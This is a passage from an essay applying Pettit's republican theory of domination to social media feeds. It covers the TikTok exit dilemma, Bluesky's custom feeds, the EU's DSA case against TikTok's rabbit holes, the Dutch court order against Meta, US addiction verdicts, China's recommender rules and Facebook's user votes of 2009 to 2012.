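General hostility to technology companies is a less likely explanation. Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same questions of 272 students who used map apps such as Google Maps. On average, the students wanted a considerable sum to have everyone's map apps switched off, and only 5% preferred a world without the apps.

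### Why the threat of leaving does so little

Combining the averages for TikTok gives the value of each outcome to a typical user. Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to this user over four weeks. The user would give up $24 to have that, so using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24. They would need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so being the only one off it is worth −$24 − $55 = −$79. If everyone else quit, they would still need $39 to quit too, so being the only one on it is worth $39.

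| | The other students stay | The other students leave |
|---|---|---|
| The user stays | −$24 | $39 |
| The user leaves | −$79 | $0 |

In both columns, the user does better by staying, but if everyone stays, they all end up at −$24 when they could all have been at $0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table treats averages as if they described one person, and it assumes that all the other students would leave, which the researchers did not promise. But the figures for Instagram show the same pattern.

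This makes exit a weaker check than it was in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves. In that model, staying away was always worth zero, so no company could keep users who would be worse off than zero. On a campus where everyone else uses TikTok, staying away is worth −$79 to the typical user. If TikTok changed its ranking and made the feed worth $30 less to this user, using TikTok would be worth −$54 instead of −$24. That is still better than leaving, so the user would stay. TikTok could reduce the feed's value by up to $55 before the typical user left.

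If students agreed to leave TikTok together, they would need some way of holding one another to the agreement. The typical user would still value TikTok at $39 after the others had gone, and would be tempted to go back.

A company can also keep users by making life worse for people who leave. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone users that a friend doesn't own an iPhone. If this embarrasses the friend into buying one, Apple gains a customer without improving its phone. The economists argue in a summary of their Brookings Institution policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), that their findings particularly support restricting design features that punish non-users.

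In Pettit's terms, the students' predicament isn't itself domination, because no single agent keeps them on TikTok, and a student who stays because their friends do is not at those friends' mercy. But the predicament weakens their ability to leave, which should be a check on the company's power over the feed.

How much it weakens the check varies a lot between users. Among those who wanted a world without the platform, 76% of Instagram users but only 40% of TikTok users said they kept using it for fear of missing out. A third of these TikTok users mentioned addiction, so part of what keeps them there is a self-control problem that would remain if their friends left. When the researchers asked the same groups how they would feel as the only person to leave, about a third said they would feel left out and about a third said they wouldn't mind, so exit looks like a real option for the latter.

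The average of $55 for four weeks, or about $2 a day, covers very different people. It could be seen as a small barrier to leaving, which seems fair for a student who watches dance videos. But we can learn little from it about how hard leaving would be for a shopkeeper whose customers are all on Instagram, or for the neighbour who posted the notice about the library. If the neighbour leaves Facebook in protest at how it ranks council news, even fewer people will hear about the next vote.

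The threat of leaving has two further weaknesses, whatever the price of leaving. First, a user who leaves on Friday because the feed hid posts about Thursday's vote has still missed the vote and, on Pettit's account, was unfree until they left. Second, people leave or complain only over changes they notice.

### Picking a ranking on Bluesky

Leaving a platform is hard partly because platforms bundle their ranking with access to friends. A user who wants to escape Facebook's ranking entirely has to give up their Facebook friends. Bluesky, a network that resembles Twitter, lets people change the ranking without losing their friends.

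Bluesky launched in February 2023 for invited users and opened to everyone a year later. By January 2026 it had more than 42 million users (Perez, 2026, *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap*). The app offers a chronological feed of the accounts a user follows and a recommended feed called Discover, which the company runs. Users can add any number of custom feeds, which outsiders design and host, and switch between them with a tap.

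*Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, made for academics. When a user opens it, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed creator's server. The server chooses and orders the posts by whatever method the creator likes, then sends the list back for the app to display. Bluesky's engineers don't set the weights and need not know them. The feed's creators launched it by announcing it in a post and asking people to spread the word.

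Researchers call this kind of software middleware because it sits between a platform's posts and the reader. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of people who make custom feeds, argues that Bluesky's feeds are the first widely used middleware for ranking posts.

Choosing a ranking in this way avoids the students' dilemma, because what a person gives up by switching doesn't depend on what anyone else does. If one person switches to a custom feed and their friends stay on Discover, they can all still follow and reply to one another. If a feed's creator started burying posts about the library, readers who noticed could leave the feed immediately.

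One of the most popular custom feeds, For You, closely resembles the recommenders on larger platforms. Someone known as spacecowboy runs it from a gaming computer in their living room, and it recommends posts by finding people who like the same things as the user and looking at what else they have liked (Willison, 2026). It therefore ranks by engagement, but its users chose that ranking and can drop it without losing anything else. This suggests that, for Pettit, the problem with engagement ranking is less the use of likes than who decides how they count.

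Spacecowboy could still rewrite the formula at any time without asking anyone. Readers of a custom feed are like workers in Pettit's ideal labour market, because someone controls the ranking but it doesn't have to be any particular person. Creators also have their own interests. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) points out that running a popular feed is a good way to gain followers. Creators also receive the identifier of each user who opens their feed, and could study what their readers do.

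### How many people choose

About 72,000 people use For You, roughly one in 600 of Bluesky's 42 million users. Its share of regular users is probably higher, because many of the 42 million seldom open the app. Earlier figures were also low. *Bluesky* (2024), a study of the network, counted 39,639 custom feeds, which 139,033 people had publicly liked. Bluesky had passed three million users some months before, according to *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024), so fewer than 5% of users had liked a custom feed. The share who used one was probably higher, because people can use a feed without liking it, and each user's list of saved feeds is private.

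Not all of these feeds were real alternatives to a recommender. Most of them gathered posts that contained certain keywords, as a hashtag does. Someone who already knew to look for the library vote could have avoided missing it by using such a feed to follow every post that mentioned the library. Only 0.09% of the feeds tailored their selection to each reader, as a recommender does, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, because such feeds are much harder to build and run.

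The same study found that one outside service, Skyfeed, hosted about 86% of all custom feeds. The 86% figure overstates Skyfeed's importance, since those feeds carried only 30% of the posts that custom feeds selected. But Skyfeed's operator could still have shut down most of the custom feeds available to users. In 2026, Bluesky's app still had no tool for making custom feeds, so creators without programming skills continued to depend on services like Skyfeed.

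Bluesky keeps a good deal of control. It writes the app, runs the feed search tool, and decides what new users see before they choose anything. Its plans for 2026 included improving Discover. If most of the neighbour's followers read Discover, Bluesky's ranking determines how many of them see the notice. The neighbour can't change that by picking a different feed, because custom feeds only let people choose what they themselves read.

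Because the app requests the list from the creator's server, Bluesky could presumably stop asking, or add its own posts to the list. But Bluesky is more constrained than Musk was, because its posts travel over the AT Protocol, a public set of technical rules that other developers can use. If Bluesky closed its app to custom feeds, a rival could in principle offer an app that displayed the same posts and kept the feeds. Nobody has tested how many users would switch, and those who stayed would still see whatever Bluesky chose to show them.

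### Controls that a company can take back

Larger platforms have also added controls. Meta lets users of Threads, its rival to X and Bluesky, build feeds from keywords and chosen profiles, and pin up to 128 feeds. eMarketer's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains* presents this as a response to Bluesky's growth. If so, this is some evidence for Taylor's view, because the threat that users might leave Threads gave more choice to those who stayed.

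On Threads, though, Meta decides what a custom feed can do. A user can list topics and people but can't bring in a ranking made by someone outside Meta, and the usual "For You" feed remains alongside the custom one. Meta could withdraw the tool in the next update, so its users are like the worker in Pettit's example whose employer lets them speak freely at election time.

A control can also be available but work poorly. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns for a more open internet, had more than 20,000 volunteers test YouTube's buttons for rejecting videos. The most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube had not promised that one click would remove a whole subject, and a company might reasonably hesitate to infer that much from it. But users who pressed "Not interested" had no way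 to find out how much the click affected their recommendations or to increase its effect.

Newer tools let users be more specific. In December 2025, Instagram began showing some users a list of the topics it thought they liked, and let them ask for more or less of each. A user can now reject a subject that they keep clicking on, which corrects one of the faults of engagement as a guide to what people want. But Instagram still decides which topics appear on the list and how far a user's request changes the ranking.

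The EU has created a legal right to a feed without profiling, which a company can't take back as it could these tools. Still, a right to switch may not change much if people don't use it. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study had stayed on X's default feed, although they could switch to the chronological one with a tap.

### Can exit cure a problem of structure?

Radical republicans, who share Gädeke's and Hasan's view that systems can dominate people, think it is a mistake to rely on exit and consent at all. Alex Gourevitch, a radical republican, gives the example of workers in a society where a few people own all the productive property. Each worker can leave any employer but has to work for some employer. Gourevitch says these workers assent to their jobs without really consenting.

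Applied to platforms, the argument is roughly that a network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, so a few networks grow very large and newcomers struggle. Investors will fund years of losses to help a network reach that size. The winners end up owning the infrastructure people depend on for friends, work and public debate. Public services come to depend on it too. During the pandemic, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on a system from Google and Apple, so someone who gave up every social network would still have dealt with those companies through their government.

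On this view, consent doesn't protect users either. People agree to long terms they haven't read, because otherwise they can't use the service. The political theorist Michael Thompson adds that the powerful can shape what others regard as normal, which he calls constitutive domination. A user who has only seen ranked feeds may not realise that a company chose the ranking, and so may never look for another feed. Radical republicans therefore want to change the structure, for instance by regulating platforms as utilities, like water or electricity, or by building networks that the public owns and governs.

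Taylor's theory contains the best reply. He agrees that a bare right to leave isn't enough and can even make things worse. When leaving a bad employer becomes slightly easier, the workers with the best prospects go, and those who remain have less influence. The same could happen in a town that gets its news from Facebook. Residents with other sources would leave, and those who most needed the feed would be left without the neighbours most likely to complain about it. Taylor concludes that the state should make exit affordable for everyone, through competition and through help such as relocation vouchers or a basic income.

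According to this reply, structures matter because they make it hard to escape from particular agents. Frank Lovett imagines an island whose slave masters all repent one day and sail away. The former slaves may still be hungry, but Lovett says that nobody dominates them any more. Similarly, if TikTok had no owner and nobody could alter its ranking, students who stayed off it would still miss out, but they would not be subject to anyone's power over the feed. So the radical republicans can be entirely right about how platforms grow without showing that the structure itself also dominates people.

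But Taylor's remedies need adjusting to fit a social network. Money and a safe place to live may be enough to free a wife who wants a divorce, because she doesn't need other wives to divorce too. A student who leaves TikTok loses part of its value because the other students are still there. To compensate the average student for leaving while the others stay, the state would have to pay $55 every four weeks, or $715 a year, for as long as the student stayed away.

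Leaving a platform would be easier if people could stay in touch with friends who still used it. Someone who changes telephone company can still ring people who haven't, and custom feeds similarly let users change how their posts are ranked without losing their contacts. If large platforms had to work this way, a user's threat to leave would be much more effective. The requirement would also change the platforms' technical structure considerably, so Taylor and the radical republicans could support the same reform for different reasons.

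Taylor and Thompson would still disagree about whether the reform was enough. Most people on X kept the default feed when another was available, and few people on Bluesky seem to have sought out custom ones. Taylor could say that these users are content, and Thompson could say that they are used to what they have been given. The figures fit both explanations. Even a publicly owned network would need someone to choose the default feed, and many users would probably never change it.

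## Whether law can force a feed to track users' interests: the EU and TikTok

If users can't put much pressure on a company by leaving, a legislature might apply that pressure for them. The European Union has tried this with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2022. The Act gives online platforms duties and adds stricter ones for "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces the stricter duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

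Such a law constrains the company from outside, a protection that the kind master's slaves lack. But under Pettit's test, it also matters whose interests and opinions the constraint makes the company follow. A regulator strong enough to control a feed could also become a master itself.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches the DSA. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more TikTok recommends similar ones. The Commission calls the result a rabbit hole and thinks it can damage mental health when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for children and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's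 fuller explanation that TikTok treats repeated watching as a positive sign of interest, even when the subject is weight loss.

An invented example shows how quickly a feed could narrow in this way. Suppose that 5% of a user's videos are about losing weight. The user watches each of these for 20 seconds, perhaps out of worry rather than pleasure, and each of the rest for 10. The recommender gives each subject a share of the next session equal to its share of viewing time in the last. If the first session has 100 videos, the user spends 5 × 20 = 100 seconds on weight loss and 95 × 10 = 950 seconds on everything else. Weight loss therefore gets 100/1,050 of the second session, or 9.5%.

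| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of videos about weight loss | 5% | 9.5% | 17% | 30% | 46% | 63% |

The ratio of weight-loss videos to other videos doubles each session, although the user's habits never change. If the user presses "Not interested" and this halves the ratio, the share of weight-loss videos drops from 63% to 46%, but it returns to 63% one session later. If the user refreshes the feed, the share restarts at 5% and takes five sessions to return to 63%.

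Commission officials described similar results from TikTok's far more complicated recommender to journalists, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. They said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. In the press release that Bot Mutiny quotes, the Commission says TikTok ranks by viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content". If so, TikTok lets users say what they want to see less of, but follows their viewing behaviour instead.

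The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok. It also studied roughly 20,000 videos, with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and system-design specialists. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including some from trends such as "what I eat in a day". One official said investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. The officials would not describe their testing methods, because platforms could then game them. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge.

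TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing before any final decision.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. In the invented example, ignoring viewing time would keep weight-loss videos at 5% of the feed. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and one described the case as "addressing a business model".

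In February 2026 the European Commission had already objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender, which its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists as addictive features. The Commission was also dissatisfied with TikTok's tools for limiting use, because users could easily dismiss the time reminders and parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*.

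In July the Commission issued a similar preliminary finding against Meta. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that features of Instagram and Facebook, including personalised recommendations, shift the brain into "autopilot mode". This resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' picture of an impulsive self that keeps scrolling after the reflective self wants to stop.

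### What TikTok had written about the risk

The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 assessment. TikTok called rabbit holes "Concentrated Content" and acknowledged that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm their well-being even if each video follows the rules.

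But TikTok assessed Concentrated Content together with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, as one broad category. It rated the category's risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Isola points out that TikTok gave little information about what its recommender shows someone after a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether they become more extreme.

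TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to prevent runs of similar videos in a user's recommendations. The company didn't specify how much repetition it allows. As evidence for the medium rating, it cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so counting removals can't show whether it works. A company could remove every video that breaks its rules and still show a worried user sixty permitted ones about dieting.

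This resembles the power of negligent indifference that Pettit describes. TikTok knew that its recommender could produce harmful sequences, but the assessment does not show that the company measured them carefully. TikTok may have better unpublished evidence, which it will have the chance to present to the Commission.

TikTok has also decided which users get its safeguards. Martin recounts the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a comparison group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The case shows how much discretion TikTok had over what vulnerable people saw. It doesn't show bad intent, because companies need comparison groups to find out whether a safeguard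 works, and the review doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him.

### What each duty forces a company to do

The assessment is one of four DSA duties that bear on ranking.

| Duty | What the company must do | What it must track |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (Article 27) | Explain the main ranking parameters in its terms of service | Neither interests nor opinions |
| A feed without profiling (Article 38) | Offer at least one option for each recommender that does not use a profile of the user | Opinions, on one question |
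| Systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35) | Assess certain harms from its service each year and take effective steps against them | Some interests |
| Data for researchers (Article 40) | Let qualified outsiders study those harms | Neither, directly |

Under the first duty, a company must explain which criteria matter most in its ranking and why some matter more than others, but it need not publish the weights. Facebook could probably have complied in 2018 by writing that comments counted for more than likes because they showed that people were talking to one another. A user who read this would not have known that a long comment was worth thirty likes, and would have had no power to change that weight. The duty does make some secret favours riskier. If X again multiplied its owner's score by 1,000 without mentioning it, the Commission could argue that X had concealed a main parameter.

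The second duty requires the company to let each user decide whether it uses a profile of them. It doesn't require a chronological feed. TikTok announced in 2023 that Europeans who switched off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world. Their feed would still be based on engagement, but other people's rather than their own. Someone who objects to counting comments at all can't express that by choosing between the two feeds.

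Only the third duty applies to the ranking objective. The harms it covers include damage to public debate, elections, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. If the Commission can require TikTok to stop using viewing time in its ranking because this harms users, it can force the ranking to follow some of their interests, even at a cost to the company. Pressure from advertisers, staff or competitors did not do this reliably.

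However, the duty concerns systemic risks, whereas Pettit asks whether a private party must track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. A platform could reduce harm across a country and still rank the neighbour's notice about the library vote so low that few people see it. Article 17 of the Act does cover individual posts, but it requires reasons only when a platform demotes a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The notice broke no rule, and the platform owes nobody an individual explanation for a low engagement score.

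Giving researchers data does not change anyone's feed, but the Act's other duties would be much weaker without it, because researchers might catch a company breaking those duties. Users rarely notice changes in ranking, and what academics could study in 2020 depended on Meta's cooperation. A legal right to data makes outside research less reliant on the company's goodwill. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that in October 2025, three years after the Act's adoption, the Commission preliminarily found that researchers' access to data at TikTok and other platforms did not really work.

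### A choice that Meta had to remember

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in September 2025 to make the chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram easy to reach and to have the apps remember a user's choice. Both apps already offered a chronological feed, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched them back to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The suit concerned a smaller matter than TikTok's ranking objective.

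The District Court of Amsterdam largely agreed on 2 October 2025. The DSA requires platforms that offer several rankings to let users select one directly and easily. The court also held that resetting the choice was a "dark pattern", a deceptive or manipulative design that the Act forbids (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). Making people choose repeatedly tired them out and infringed their autonomy. The court gave Meta two weeks to keep Dutch users' choices in place, with a penalty of €100,000 per day of delay, up to €5 million.

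In a passage that Fabbri quotes, the judges called users' freedom to choose a recommender "fundamental to the exercise of freedom of information gathering", which a democratic election requires. Pettit could say much the same about a basic liberty, at least for people who rely on Facebook or Instagram for news.

Before the ruling, a user's choice of the chronological feed lasted only until Meta's app switched back to the other one. After the ruling, the choice lasted because a court would penalise Meta for undoing it, whatever Meta preferred. On this one question, the law made a feed follow each user's opinion, and Dutch users seem to have gained some of the control that Pettit describes.

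The changes were slow to arrive, though. Bits of Freedom had used an urgent procedure because the Netherlands had a parliamentary election on 29 October. Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months, and also that any order should apply only until the election. It got an extension to 31 December and introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election. About 4% of users still had the old interface in mid-March, which Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

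Meta appealed but withdrew its substantive objections one working day before the hearing, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). It still disputed the urgency of the case and the deadline. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order (Reuters, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*, 2026). The court also doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the original maximum had been too weak an incentive.

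Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not reassess the facts. Fabbri thinks a ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence courts across the EU, while a ruling for Meta might let it restore the old design. The current order protects only users in the Netherlands, though the DSA applies in all 27 member states.

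Checking compliance was laborious too. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing with help from users and technical experts. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the interface. When testers saw something unexpected, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or non-compliance. By August, Bits of Freedom thought Meta appeared to be complying.

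Meta had argued that the Commission and other European regulators, not national courts, should deal with the issue. Users are probably better off if both can act. If only a regulator can act, users depend on its willingness to take up their complaint, whereas Bits of Freedom could go to court without asking the Commission. But users still have to care enough to switch. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for experts to help it find out how often people use such controls. The order also does not help the neighbour if most of their followers stay on the profiled feed.

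### Negligence before American juries

The United States has no equivalent of the DSA, but people who think a platform has harmed them can ask a jury for damages. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that campaigners also welcomed a New Mexico verdict from the day before.

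A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Kaley's lawyers therefore did not have to prove that anyone at Meta or YouTube wanted to hurt her. Good intentions, a company's usual defence, are not enough to defeat such a claim, which fits the view that indifference can be as much of a wrong as malice. To award punitive damages in California, a jury must also find malice, oppression or fraud, though malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety.

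These verdicts concern harm that has already happened, whereas domination can exist without any harm. They can still constrain a company in advance if it expects to pay damages. Suppose an autoplay feature earns $100 million a year and seriously injures 1,000 users. If 1% of them sue and win $6 million each, the company pays $60 million and has a reason to keep the feature. If 3% do, it pays $180 million and has a reason to drop it. The constraint depends on how many people can afford to sue and can prove what caused their illness. Proving this is hard when a teenager's life contains many other possible causes.

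It also covers only an interest in avoiding serious injury, and a person who missed the library vote has no such injury to show a jury. Because American law protects platforms from most liability for what other people post, Kaley's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. A company could redesign those features and keep the same ranking objective.

The trial judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and the companies have settled several rather than face juries. TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled with Kaley before her trial. Meta's $17 billion agreement in August resolved the claims of 47 states, according to Ortutay.

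Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) described the next case, in late October, as only the second by individual plaintiffs to go to trial. Within days, Meta settled with both plaintiffs, as CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* reported, although Snap remained a defendant. A settlement compensates the person who sued but gives other users no finding about what the company must change. TikTok also recently settled with Alabama, and Commission officials told journalists that the settlement's terms did not address the recommender as deeply as their own case.

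### A regulator that is slow or mistaken

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took nearly three years to reach a preliminary finding on rabbit holes. Ströbele Romero notes that DSA cases have no fixed deadlines. TikTok can change a ranking weight in a day, so by the time the Commission has proved that one version of the feed was harmful, users may be on another. A duty to test the algorithm regularly might help, provided TikTok had to show outsiders the results.

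The possible fine is large, but outsiders can't say how large because neither TikTok nor ByteDance publishes its worldwide revenue. Ströbele Romero adds that past fines under the Act have been far below the 6% limit and that the Commission would rather fix the problem than punish TikTok. That may suit users better than a long court fight, but it also lets TikTok negotiate over what counts as fixed, and users have no part in those negotiations.

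The Commission could also misjudge what people want. Someone who is grieving may find videos about sadness comforting, and someone under medical advice to lose weight may want many videos about diets. A regulator that changed everyone's feed solely because psychologists judged some content harmful would fail Pettit's test, even if the psychologists were right.

The Commission has partly avoided this problem through its choice of remedy. It wants TikTok to give people's explicit preferences more weight than the time they spend watching, rather than to remove videos about weight loss. It took experts to argue that the present feed does harm, but users would have more say in what replaced it.

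The two approaches conflict when a user with an eating disorder explicitly asks for more dieting videos. Following the request would respect the user's stated opinion but might make them seriously ill. Under the systemic-risk duty, TikTok would presumably have to limit the videos anyway. Pettit could approve if the user would endorse the limit when well, much as Andrea endorsed Bob's refusal to return the key. But neither TikTok nor the Commission can easily find out whether the user would endorse it. Time limits that users set for themselves avoid this problem because the user decides in advance.

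Other drawbacks are possible. A user who never likes, shares or comments gives the recommender little data except viewing time, so their feed might become duller. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what users said they wanted made them happier but also removed more of their political opponents' tweets. The DSA requires companies to protect both public debate and well-being, and a regulator could find that improving one made the other worse. Someone other than the individual user would then have to choose between them.

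It is also unclear how much repetition would be acceptable. Isola criticises TikTok for not stating how much it tolerates, but the Commission has not announced a number either. Fabbri suggests that the Commission may prefer to wait for companies to propose designs, because they could easily challenge its own view of a good feed on technical grounds. This gives companies room to experiment but leaves them and users unsure what the law requires.

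Two proposals would make some of the rules more definite. The KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. A company could satisfy the word "solely" by adding a small weight for survey answers and keeping everything else. The Commission had also planned to publish a draft Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. Isola expected it to require accessible controls for switching off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

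### China's rules and the condition on the state

China regulated recommenders before the EU did. Its *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services* took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, led the four government bodies that issued them.

Several of the Chinese provisions are ones a European consumer group would support. Companies must tell users that an algorithm is recommending content and publish its basic principles. They must offer an option that doesn't use personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. Users can also select or delete the tags that a company uses to describe them, so a person could remove "weight loss" from their profile. The rules forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, and they add protections for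 children, older people and workers who get their orders from an app. On paper, a Chinese user of Douyin has more control over the feed than an American user of TikTok.

The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the Chinese authorities' term for uplifting content that supports the official line. Companies must display approved kinds of material prominently, such as on home pages and lists of popular searches. If an algorithm can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must file details with the regulator. A notice urging residents to attend a council meeting and oppose a closure might attract attention under such a rule.

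Chinese companies are therefore much less free than American ones to rank posts as they like. Their users are still not free, because the state can order a company to push a subject down the feed, and the public can neither vote out the officials responsible in a competitive election nor rely on independent courts to stop them.

A rule against addiction can serve users well for years and still leave them at the mercy of whoever wrote it. If the government answered that most people want less addictive feeds and better protection for children, it might be right, but it would be repeating the kind master's defence. Some of its rules are nearly the same as the DSA's, so the difference between the two regimes can't lie only in the content of the rules.

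Pettit distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by the state, and thinks a law that ends the first can easily produce the second. In *On the People's Terms* he accepts that states must interfere with people through taxes, penalties and regulation. This interference does not dominate them if they share equally in controlling it and their control doesn't depend on the government's goodwill. For Pettit, this control includes elections, courts, a free press and organisations that challenge particular decisions.

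By this standard the EU does much better than China, but not perfectly. Voters elect the European Parliament and the national governments that adopted the DSA. Parliament can dismiss the Commission, though only as a whole and by a two-thirds vote, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions before the EU's courts. Bits of Freedom won its case without needing permission from any official. But an individual user has only a remote influence on what the Commission demands of TikTok. The Commission both investigates a company and decides whether it broke the law, and in this case it keeps its testing methods secret.

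These weaknesses would matter more if the Commission began telling platforms which lawful opinions to promote. A future Commission might be tempted to try, because it has the power to act against risks to public debate and people disagree about what those risks are. The TikTok case looks safer because the remedy concerns how the feed responds to users, not which political views it contains. A court could strike down an order that went further, but it would have to act while the posts still mattered, and it took three months to get a setting changed in the Amsterdam case.

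Control can also fail because the regulator is too timid. Fabbri notes that the Commission has moved cautiously on parts of the DSA while the Trump administration presses it over European digital rules, but he doubts that this pressure alone explains the lack of guidance on recommenders. If the Commission dropped a case to avoid a trade dispute, European users' feeds would depend partly on a government that Europeans cannot vote out.

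## Whether users can control a platform together: Facebook's votes of 2009 to 2012

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on the site's governing documents and promised to follow the result if enough of them took part. This gave them a more direct say in Facebook's rules than European users have in the Commission's demands.

### A promise to obey

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service without telling anyone and appeared to claim permanent rights over whatever people posted. EPIC, an American privacy group, reports in *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) that Facebook withdrew the change after 150,000 users formed a protest group.

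On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment and vote on two replacement documents. One listed the company's principles, and the other set out the rights and responsibilities of Facebook and its users. The vote would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Later changes would also go to a vote if 7,000 people commented on them.

The offer was unusual. Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos note in *A Democracy called Facebook?* that most platforms rely on "notice and consent", which means showing people the terms and asking them to agree.

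| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 0.32% | About 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | About 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.07% | About 300 million |

ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported that 74.4% of voters supported the new documents in April 2009. Turnout was about a hundredth of what the rule required, but Facebook adopted the documents anyway. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) blamed the low turnout partly on the subject, because the old and new terms overlapped so much that finding the differences took an hour of eye-straining reading.

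In November 2012 Facebook proposed to stop holding votes. Elliot Schrage, its vice president of communications, explained in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents* (2012) that the rule triggering a vote after 7,000 comments had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. Users would still have seven days to comment on changes, and could also send questions to the chief privacy officer and watch her webcasts.

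The same package would let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram, which it had recently bought. The Daily Dot reported that the package drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered a vote on all of it. Of those who voted, 589,141 people (88%) wanted to keep the existing documents. Schrage (2012) replied the next day in *Our Site Governance Vote* that turnout had been too low to bind the company, and the new documents took effect at once.

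Users could only accept or reject the package as a whole, so some of the 88% may have cared more about their data than about voting. But Facebook waived its turnout rule in 2009, when voters agreed with it, and relied on the rule in December 2012, when they disagreed.

### Who controlled the voting

In March 2009, before anyone had voted, five Cambridge computer scientists called the scheme "democracy theatre". Their paper, *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009), pointed out that Facebook would choose the alternatives on the ballot, decide who counted as an active user and run the vote. Facebook could also make changes for "administrative reasons", a term it did not define, without consulting anyone.

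They worried that Facebook might hide the ballot, but in 2012 it told people about the vote by email and in their feeds, and an outside auditor checked the count. They were right about the 30% threshold, which they thought was probably too high to reach.

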